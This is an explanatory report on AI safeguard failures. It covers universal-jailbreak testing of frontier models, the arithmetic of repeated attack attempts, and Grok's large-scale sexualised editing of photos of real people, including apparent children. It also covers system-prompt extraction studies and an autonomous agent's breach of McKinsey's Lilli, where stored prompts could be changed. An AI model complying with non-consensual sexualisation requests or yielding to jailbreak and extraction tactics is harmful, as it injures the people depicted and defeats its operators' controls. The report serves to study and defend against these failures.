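No participant found a universal jailbreak of the final system or of the two-stage system before it. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did break the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreak, the result therefore shows mainly what those participants could do in the time they had. In February 2026, a month after the paper, the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

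### Independent tests of newer models

Anthropic used the same two-stage approach for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, this time to block help with cyberattacks. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty programme of about 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute found a bypass for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and after about two days it extended the bypass to harmful actions over several steps. It did not get the model to complete a long attack.

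OpenAI's models have held up less well in the institute's tests. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found some in every round of testing before the July 2026 launch, according to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's own account. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack.

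In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
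|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The figure of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol seems inconsistent with the AI Security Institute's results. The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI combined public techniques, while the institute's specialists developed new ones with inside access. OpenAI may also have fixed some flaws between the two tests. FAR.AI calls its test a floor. Failing it is a bad sign, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an expert.

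The best-defended models now take more effort to bypass. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes early tests of four chatbots, in which the UK's AI Security Institute got harmful answers in 90–100% of cases by repeating basic attacks five times. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the comparison covers two models released six months apart, and only certain categories of malicious request.

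That restriction matters because a company that concentrates on safeguards against biological weapons may leave the rest of its policy almost as easy to break as before. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological questions and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes the gains to developers' investment in particular safeguards, not to more capable models.

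The later figures cannot simply be added to the trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and two days for Claude Fable 5 come from different tasks and levels of access, and the AI Security Institute warned against using its Fable 5 time as a comparison. The institute's newest results, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), add no comparable figure because it ran those models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

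### Why retries matter

The formula for Dana's salary questions also applies to attackers. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a guardrail, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

After 299 attempts the chance reaches 95%. Someone typing one request a minute could make that many attempts in about five hours, and a program could do it much faster. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team sent thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a dangerous request, until it gave a detailed answer.

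Account bans make this harder. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker a 9.6% chance of success, so he will need about ten accounts on average. Bans don't strengthen the guardrail itself, but they force the attacker to obtain new accounts, perhaps with new phone numbers and payment cards, and each account leaves evidence that might connect it to the others. Bounty programmes let participants continue after being blocked, so the hours participants spend don't reflect the effect of bans.

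Monitoring can also lower the 1% itself. If the provider's staff notice the attempts and retrain the classifier, the attacker's later attempts are less likely to work. This requires the provider to keep records of conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began retaining business customers' data for 30 days, which may be a problem for companies with strict confidentiality rules.

Both measures work best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that someone has already found may work the first time, leaving no blocked attempts to count. An attacker could also practise on another company's model, or on one running on his own computer, where nobody can ban him. The provider then depends on reviewing conversations that its classifiers have allowed.

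### Has every guardrail failed?

On one reading of this record, guardrails do not work. The UK government said in December 2025 that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs an AI security company, told The Spokesman-Review that determined people can get around guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort". Even Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. If a single bypass can release something catastrophic, it is little comfort that finding it took two days instead of ten minutes, and other people may be able to reuse it without repeating the work.

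The other reading is that guardrails should be judged by how hard they are to beat, because "beaten" covers very different events. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass.

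The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, in a separate dispute that month, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

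Developers are trying to settle such arguments with a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon researchers' technique would presumably score very low on the first. The companies that wrote the scale have an interest in low scores, so it would be better for outsiders to do the rating.

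Cost is the more useful measure for most purposes, because it distinguishes a guardrail that fails for $58 from one that withstands a $14,200 search. But the risk to the public depends on the lowest cost of getting a dangerous answer from any capable model. If Grok 4.5 can give that answer, an attacker has no reason to spend two days on Fable 5, and Anthropic's better classifiers protect Anthropic more than anyone else. A strong guardrail therefore makes the most difference on a model that can do something its competitors can't.

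For those abilities, Anthropic does not rely on the classifiers alone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable is public and blocks high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research, while organizations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Part of the decision therefore depends on who is making a request rather than what it seems to mean, and ordinary access control can enforce that part. Legitimate researchers also have an alternative when Fable blocks their requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust.

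## Content-filter gaps: Grok's editing of photographs

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok in plain words to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and Grok produced them in huge numbers. People who got past Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, usually had to disguise their requests. Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), developed Grok and owned X at the time. The main faults were in the rules and in where the company applied them, so better detection of disguised requests would have done little to prevent these images.

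### From the edit button to the January restrictions

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for altering any picture on X, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also reply to someone's post, mention Grok's account and describe the change they wanted, and Grok would post the result publicly. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. Of the mentions made in replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster.

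Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. By January 3 the account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The chatbot writes that account's posts, so this was weak evidence of what xAI knew or was doing.

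The company's first restriction, on January 8 or 9, limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app remained free. TechSpot reports that even on X, the limit stopped only free users' public replies to Grok, and that people could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app.

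On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, quotes a further promise to block all users from generating such images on X in places where they are illegal. Users could get around a country-based block with a VPN, which hides their location. Neither measure applied to Grok's own app or website.

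### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, and Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, were among those who estimated the scale. Oh's count appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Estimate | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
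| Conger and colleagues, December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of adults or children |
| Oh, one day in early January | One day's images from Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |

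The figures differ partly because they rest on different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the Center counted everyone and included swimwear. None of the four totals measures how many people objected to an image, since a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented, and some users were editing photographs of themselves.

The most widely quoted figure is the Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Center found 101 such images in its sample and scaled up to the full 4.6 million. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for mistakes in judging people's ages. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This presents an estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children as a minimum number of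 illegal images.

In a manual check of the images that seemed to show people aged 18 or under, Bouchaud found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. Bouchaud's sample was not random and mostly predates the surge, so the Center's figure is probably the better guide to early January. Even at the lower rate, 4.6 million images would include thousands of this kind.

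### What journalists and researchers found afterwards

The January measures clearly affected Grok's public account. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

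Private use was another matter. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, with invented stories in which the person in the picture had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes the results:

- In mid-January Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of the 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the purpose was to degrade the person.
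- In late January it did so for 29 of 43 prompts.
- OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images in response to the same or nearly the same prompts.

Reuters could not tell whether the fall from 82% to 67% reflected a change to Grok. A simple statistical test is also inconclusive, because a gap that large between two batches of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The comparison with the other chatbots is much more informative, because it shows that existing commercial systems were well able to refuse these requests.

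Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. Other failures produced no response, a generic error or a picture of a different person, so some apparent refusals may have been malfunctions.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another gap, found by the technology news site The Verge. A male journalist uploaded photographs of himself and got intimate images from the Grok app, the chatbot on X and the Grok website, which did not require an account. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), from the French site Clubic, reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

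### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A content filter blocks any item whose score reaches its threshold. In practice, some harmless items score higher than some harmful ones, so any threshold will make mistakes. For example, a woman's own holiday photograph and a stranger's edited image of her may show the same swimsuit and receive similar scores, though only the edited image is harmful.

At a given threshold, a filter's detection rate is the share of harmful items it blocks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

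Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests. A filter with a 99% detection rate catches 990 of them and misses 10. If its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it also blocks about 500,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless requests. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 499{,}995} \approx 0.002$$

or about one in 500. Both error rates sound excellent, but harmless requests are so common that half a percent of them far outnumbers everything harmful.

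Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented rates to show the effect of a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | About 5 million |
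| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | About 500,000 |
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 100 | About 50,000 |

Using a single threshold for every category would be a mistake, because the right threshold depends on the harm. A developer might accept a low threshold for blocking sexual images of children and a high one for blocking mild insults.

Most users of an image editor might never trigger a false alarm, but a swimwear shop, a life-drawing teacher or a doctor preparing an illustration could trigger them every day. Anthropic's classifiers had a similar effect on people who asked about chemistry. Even if the average false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the rate can be much higher for people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden material, and some of them will move to a service with weaker filters.

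The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows it. A refused edit may waste a minute, but someone whose account is suspended can lose a business, and a police report is far worse. In the example, reporting every blocked request to the police would be wrong about 499 times out of 500, so a person would have to check each one first. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 4,000 hours of work a day. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

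False alarms are a weak excuse for what happened on X, however, because harmful images were common there. If the same filter had checked the Center's 4.6 million images under rules that forbade all 3 million sexualised ones, it would have blocked about 2.97 million of those and wrongly blocked only about 8,000 others. More than 99% of the images it blocked would have broken the rules. Even if a filter with the same error rates had looked only for the estimated 23,000 images of children, about half of the images it blocked would have been correctly blocked.

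### Four causes of a filter gap

Harmful content can get through a filter for four different reasons, each with its own repair.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rules allow the content | Change the rules |
| Coverage | Nothing checks a particular language, medium or product | Extend the filter to it |
| Detection | The classifier gives forbidden content too low a score | Retrain the classifier or lower the threshold |
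| Placement | The check comes too late, or on only one of several routes | Move it to a point that every request must pass |

Policy explains much of what Grok did to pictures of adults. X announced only in mid-January that it would stop editing real people into bikinis, two weeks after Musk had publicised such an image of himself. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 14 post in which Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow nudity above the waist for imaginary adults but not for real ones. SpaceXSI says that it prohibits "explicit" images of real people made without their consent. A swimsuit picture may not count as explicit, so a filter could have applied that rule perfectly and still let through many of the images that researchers counted.

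Virginia and Oregon, which sued the companies in November 2026, claim that the lax rules were deliberate. HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, a copy of an Associated Press story, reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's published system prompts instructed it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. No court has ruled on whether these instructions caused the images. Lax rules explain the images of children less well, because X said in January that it still had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. In those cases, either nothing enforced the rule or the enforcement failed.

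There is also good evidence of a gap in **coverage**, because the January restrictions left out Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics found that both could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. If xAI left them out on purpose, the omission was another policy decision. The Verge's result with photographs of a man is harder to classify. X's announcement referred to "real people", so the restrictions should have covered men, but an outsider can't tell whether the filter didn't check for them or checked and failed to detect them.

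It is unknown whether Grok's refusals varied by language. Bouchaud found that most posts mentioning Grok were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese, but did not compare refusals across these languages. Weak coverage of a few languages can matter more than their share of traffic suggests. In the example above, suppose 5% of the harmful requests are in languages where the filter detects only 70%. It would miss 15 of those 50 requests and only about 10 of the other 950, while its overall detection rate would still be nearly 98%. A developer should therefore measure the filter's detection rate separately for each language. Checking the finished image also helps, because that check works the same way whatever language the user wrote in.

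X put its first restriction on Grok's image editing in the wrong place. It blocked edits through public replies but left open the edit button and other routes to the same kind of image. A single check inside the image-editing service, after the picture is created and before anyone receives it, would have covered every route that used the service.

Removing images after publication was a poor substitute for filtering them beforehand. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15. Some images remained available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

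The least is known about **detection**. Bouchaud argues that many prompts, including requests for extremist propaganda, were so open that they suggest inputs were insufficiently filtered. A classifier may have missed obvious requests, or that route may have had no classifier at all. Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's 'Spicy Mode' And Sexual Deepfakes*, reports SpaceXSI's statement that automated screening now reviews every prompt and every finished image. Outsiders can't judge how well this works without the detection and false-alarm rates. Popular AI notes that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the lawsuit. Scores close to a threshold could explain this, as could a rule change between tests.

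Existing classifiers could at least recognise this kind of image in bulk. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort half a million pictures and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a small version of Google's Gemini, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. These studies do not prove that either method would make a good filter, because a filter has to be right about each picture, while misses and false alarms can cancel out in a total. But the results make it hard to argue that the technology to catch most of these images did not exist.

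Screening only the words of a request would have been much less reliable, because "Put her in a swimsuit" could come from a shop editing a photograph of its own model or from a stranger editing one of a child. The filter has to evaluate the photograph and the instruction together, much as Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with the question.

Consent is a different problem, because no classifier can detect it. As a rough substitute for checking consent, X could have used ordinary code to let people edit a photograph on the platform only if they had posted it themselves. Judging by Bouchaud's figures, that rule would have stopped most of the edits strangers requested in replies. It would also have blocked many harmless jokes, and it would not have stopped anyone from saving a photograph and uploading it to the Grok app.

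### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On February 3 it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026), so it could investigate how images spread on X but not the company that made the chatbot. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, announced an investigation of both companies, according to *X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes. Ofcom also arranged to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices under its control.

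Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when last updated on October 14. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no findings. It had also discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X meant only for adults. X fixed that fault, which Ofcom does not consider directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

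The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3.

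Other governments acted faster. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, and Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after X announced its restrictions. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and on January 16 California ordered the company to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images. Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection law, arguing that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. SpaceXSI blames users who deliberately worked around its protections. That may be true of some later images, but it does not fit the Reuters prompts, in which reporters asked openly for what they wanted.

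The company is also fighting a proposed class action in California, where a judge refused in September to move the case to Texas. In July, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law that penalises companies whose AI tools create such images. Clubic reports that SpaceX put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

An EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. The Commission told Google, Apple and Meta to check that their services do not offer banned apps. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones against X. The criticism is fair for X, but the Digital Services Act's risk duties apply to very large platforms, and a small standalone app can do the same harm.

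## System-prompt exposure: from Bing Chat's instructions to numbered vulnerabilities

Virginia's lawyers could quote Grok's system prompts because xAI had published them. Many companies treat theirs as secret, but users have been getting chatbots to reveal them since at least February 2023. On February 7 that year, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, according to an Ars Technica article listed in the AI Incident Database.

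Willison (2023) quoted some of the prompt, which gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. The prompt also told the chatbot to refuse any request for its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent", but this instruction failed within a day.

At first, nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have made it up. Liu noted that the chatbot consistently recited similar text, which made this less likely. MSPowerUser's *New Bing discloses alias 'Sydney,' other original directives after prompt injection attack* describes how a second student, Marvin von Hagen, confirmed Liu's findings by posing as an OpenAI developer. On February 14, a Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that the prompt was genuine, according to an update to the Ars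 Technica article in the AI Incident Database.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, write a chatbot's answer as

$$f_p(q) = \mathrm{LM}(p, q)$$

where *p* is the hidden prompt, *q* is the user's message and LM is the language model. The model can follow *p* only if *p* is part of its input. Copying from the input is also an ordinary ability, which Dana's assistant uses whenever she asks it to quote a line from the supplier's email. No setting makes a passage available for following but not for copying. A sentence that forbids disclosure makes copying less likely, with the same weakness as any other rule in a prompt.

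The application can at least check the answer against the prompt, because its code contains the exact text. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It reduced the success rate of their original attack to zero on the three models they report, including GPT-4. They then asked three other models to return the prompt in an altered form that the researchers could convert back. This barely worked on Alpaca-7B, the smallest, but it recovered about 35% of prompts from Vicuna-33B and 72% from Llama-2-chat-70B. The filter only matches wording, and a more capable model can express the same information in more ways.

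### How researchers tell a real prompt from an invented one

Language models are good at writing prompts, so a model asked for its system prompt may invent a convincing one. Researchers usually test for this by checking whether different requests produce the same text, much as Liu did. Zhang and colleagues sent up to 105 requests for each prompt and trained a classifier on 16,000 of the resulting texts. The classifier compared each text with the others to estimate how much of the real prompt it contained. Of the texts with estimates above 90%, more than 90% were successful extractions for most of the models they plotted, and about 80% were for Alpaca-7B.

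Zhang and colleagues could also partly check their results for one commercial model, because a version of Claude 3's system prompt from March 4, 2024 was public. Nine days later they extracted the prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. The texts closely matched the public version, but all of them lacked the same three sentences and included the same extra one. They suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. This is plausible because random invention would probably not omit the same sentences each time, but a model might also consistently skip the same passage.

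Consistent answers can also mislead, because they can evidently come from a model's training and have nothing to do with its prompt. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and that six of these never named the right one, whatever approach the researchers used.

### Extraction rates from 2023 to 2026

The three main studies measure success differently, so their figures do not form a trend.

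| Study and systems | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 11 models | Prompts with at least 90% of the text recovered | 68–95%, depending on the model |
| Zheng and colleagues, 41 commercial models | Close agreement between repeated attempts | All 41 |
| Zheng and colleagues, four models with known prompts | Similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical | 0.72 on average |
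| Li and colleagues, a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 prompts | Share of the prompt's key terms recovered | 31% on average |
| Li and colleagues, six agents | Share of the prompt's key terms recovered | 4–77%, depending on the agent |

The 2023 extraction rates are high partly because most of the prompts Zhang and colleagues used were short and none included an instruction to keep the prompt secret. For GPT-4, they recovered at least 90% of the text in 86% of cases and every sentence exactly in 63%. Attacking one prompt cost less than a dollar.

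The perfect score in the 2026 study needs more explanation. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that chooses among 28 conversational strategies and learns which ones work on each model. It gives each strategy *s* the score

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it and *N* is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies that the agent has rarely tried. With 20 attempts per model, it reached the required level of agreement on all 41, and 33 of them needed only a single direct question.

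But only one model, Grok, returned actual prompt text. The agent got a detailed paraphrase from 29% of the models, and from 68% it got little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest. The team reached the models through an API, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so some may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. The 100% figure therefore shows that models describe themselves consistently, but not that 41 companies had their system prompts exposed.

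Other results from the same study are stronger. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its system prompt, it disclosed nearly 7,000 tokens of instructions. The instructions they obtained for one of its subagents closely matched (0.94 similarity) a copy that others had taken from the software's files. Their agent also scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming agents whose prompts are available in their source code.

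They tested defences on four models, using system prompts they had written. The figures below are similarity scores, so a lower score means better protection.

| Model | No defence | Instruction not to reveal the prompt | Detailed description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
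| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a plain instruction offers minimal protection, because it lowered the average score by only 6%, compared with 18% for the detailed description.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that conclusion, which depends on what a similarity score means. Li and colleagues measured similarity in meaning, but also counted how many of a prompt's key terms an attack recovered, such as tool names and specific restrictions. One older method scored 41% for similarity on their chatbot but recovered 0.3% of the key terms. Another scored 73% on an agent called UFO and recovered none. Zheng and colleagues used a different similarity measure, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a score of 0.6 may mean only that the attacker has learned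 what the prompt is about.

The choice of measure also affects how well the plain instruction seems to work. In a separate test on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues added an instruction against disclosure and attacked with their new method. Similarity fell only from 81% to 73%, but the share of key terms fell from 50% to 15%. A plain instruction may therefore protect the important details better than the other study suggests, at least until someone designs an attack to get around it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the test should be repeated on newer ones.

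System prompts are harder to extract from agents, because outsiders often see only what an agent does and not what it writes. Li and colleagues put requests for the prompt on web pages that six agents viewed. The five older methods recovered no key terms from the prompt in 24 of the 30 method-agent pairs. The new method, which reconstructs a prompt section by section, recovered some key terms from every agent.

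### A revealed prompt with a CVE number

In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck assigned the number CVE-2026-126767 to a system-prompt exposure flaw in REMS, a monitoring tool from OpsTree Solutions. The flaw affects versions up to 1.0.0. According to GCVE, a user with an account could get the tool's chat assistant to disclose its hidden system prompt, including "internal orchestration instructions". VulnCheck rated the severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0 and 4.3 under CVSS 3.1, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. CISA noted that a proof of concept exists.

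The same disclosure would not count as a vulnerability under Microsoft's rules, and 0DIN would rate it low. The disagreement is understandable, because the description of CVE-2026-126767 mentions no password or customer data in the prompt. The harm it describes is indirect, because the leaked text would help someone write further prompt injections. A patch can make the assistant less likely to repeat its instructions, but OpsTree could fix the problem more permanently by keeping anything useful to an attacker out of the instructions.

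Li and colleagues tried to measure how much a stolen prompt helps with later injections. They define its "adversarial utility" as the difference between two attack success rates (ASR):

$$U = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with prompt}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without prompt}}$$

On their chatbot, an injection succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% with the one their method had recovered. However, the two injections also differed in wording, so the stolen text may not explain the increase. The older method, which had recovered only 0.3% of the key terms, still raised the success rate to 40.7%, so much of the gain probably came from the new wording. A fairer comparison would have kept the wording the same and replaced the stolen prompt with an invented one.

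### The prompts in McKinsey's database

An attacker can also get a system prompt without asking a model for it. More than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal AI assistant, Lilli. On February 28, 2026, the security start-up CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent to attack Lilli. The agent found a SQL injection flaw and 22 API endpoints that required no login, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the production database, which contained 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 95 system prompts. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) adds that the attack was invited through a vulnerability programme.

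These figures come from CodeWall, which published its account on March 9. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, which limits what outsiders can verify. McKinsey said it had fixed the problems within hours and that an outside investigation found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true if the agent established what it could reach without opening client material, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

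D'Angelo classifies the case as a failure of application security. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, likewise said it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". They are right about the cause, since nobody tricked Lilli's model. Better refusals or an output filter would have made no difference. The fixes are a login check on every endpoint and the parameterised queries that programmers have long used against SQL injection.

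The consequences do depend on the AI, because CodeWall's agent could reportedly change the prompts as well as read them. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how an attacker could have silently altered Lilli's behaviour for all its users. The attacker could, for instance, have added a sentence instructing Lilli to favour a particular supplier in every recommendation. Training a model to rank its sources by authority would not help, and might make matters worse, because the attacker's sentence would be marked as coming from the developer. An ordinary prompt injection usually has to reach each victim separately, whereas this change would affect everyone until somebody noticed it.

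McKinsey could have limited this danger by letting Lilli's database account read prompts but not change them. A record of approved versions, with an alert whenever the live text differs, would also expose tampering.

### OWASP's change from system prompts to hidden context

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP told developers that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It considered what developers put in the prompt, such as passwords, and the access checks they left to the model to be bigger problems than exposure of the prompt's wording. It also noted that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the application and observing its answers.

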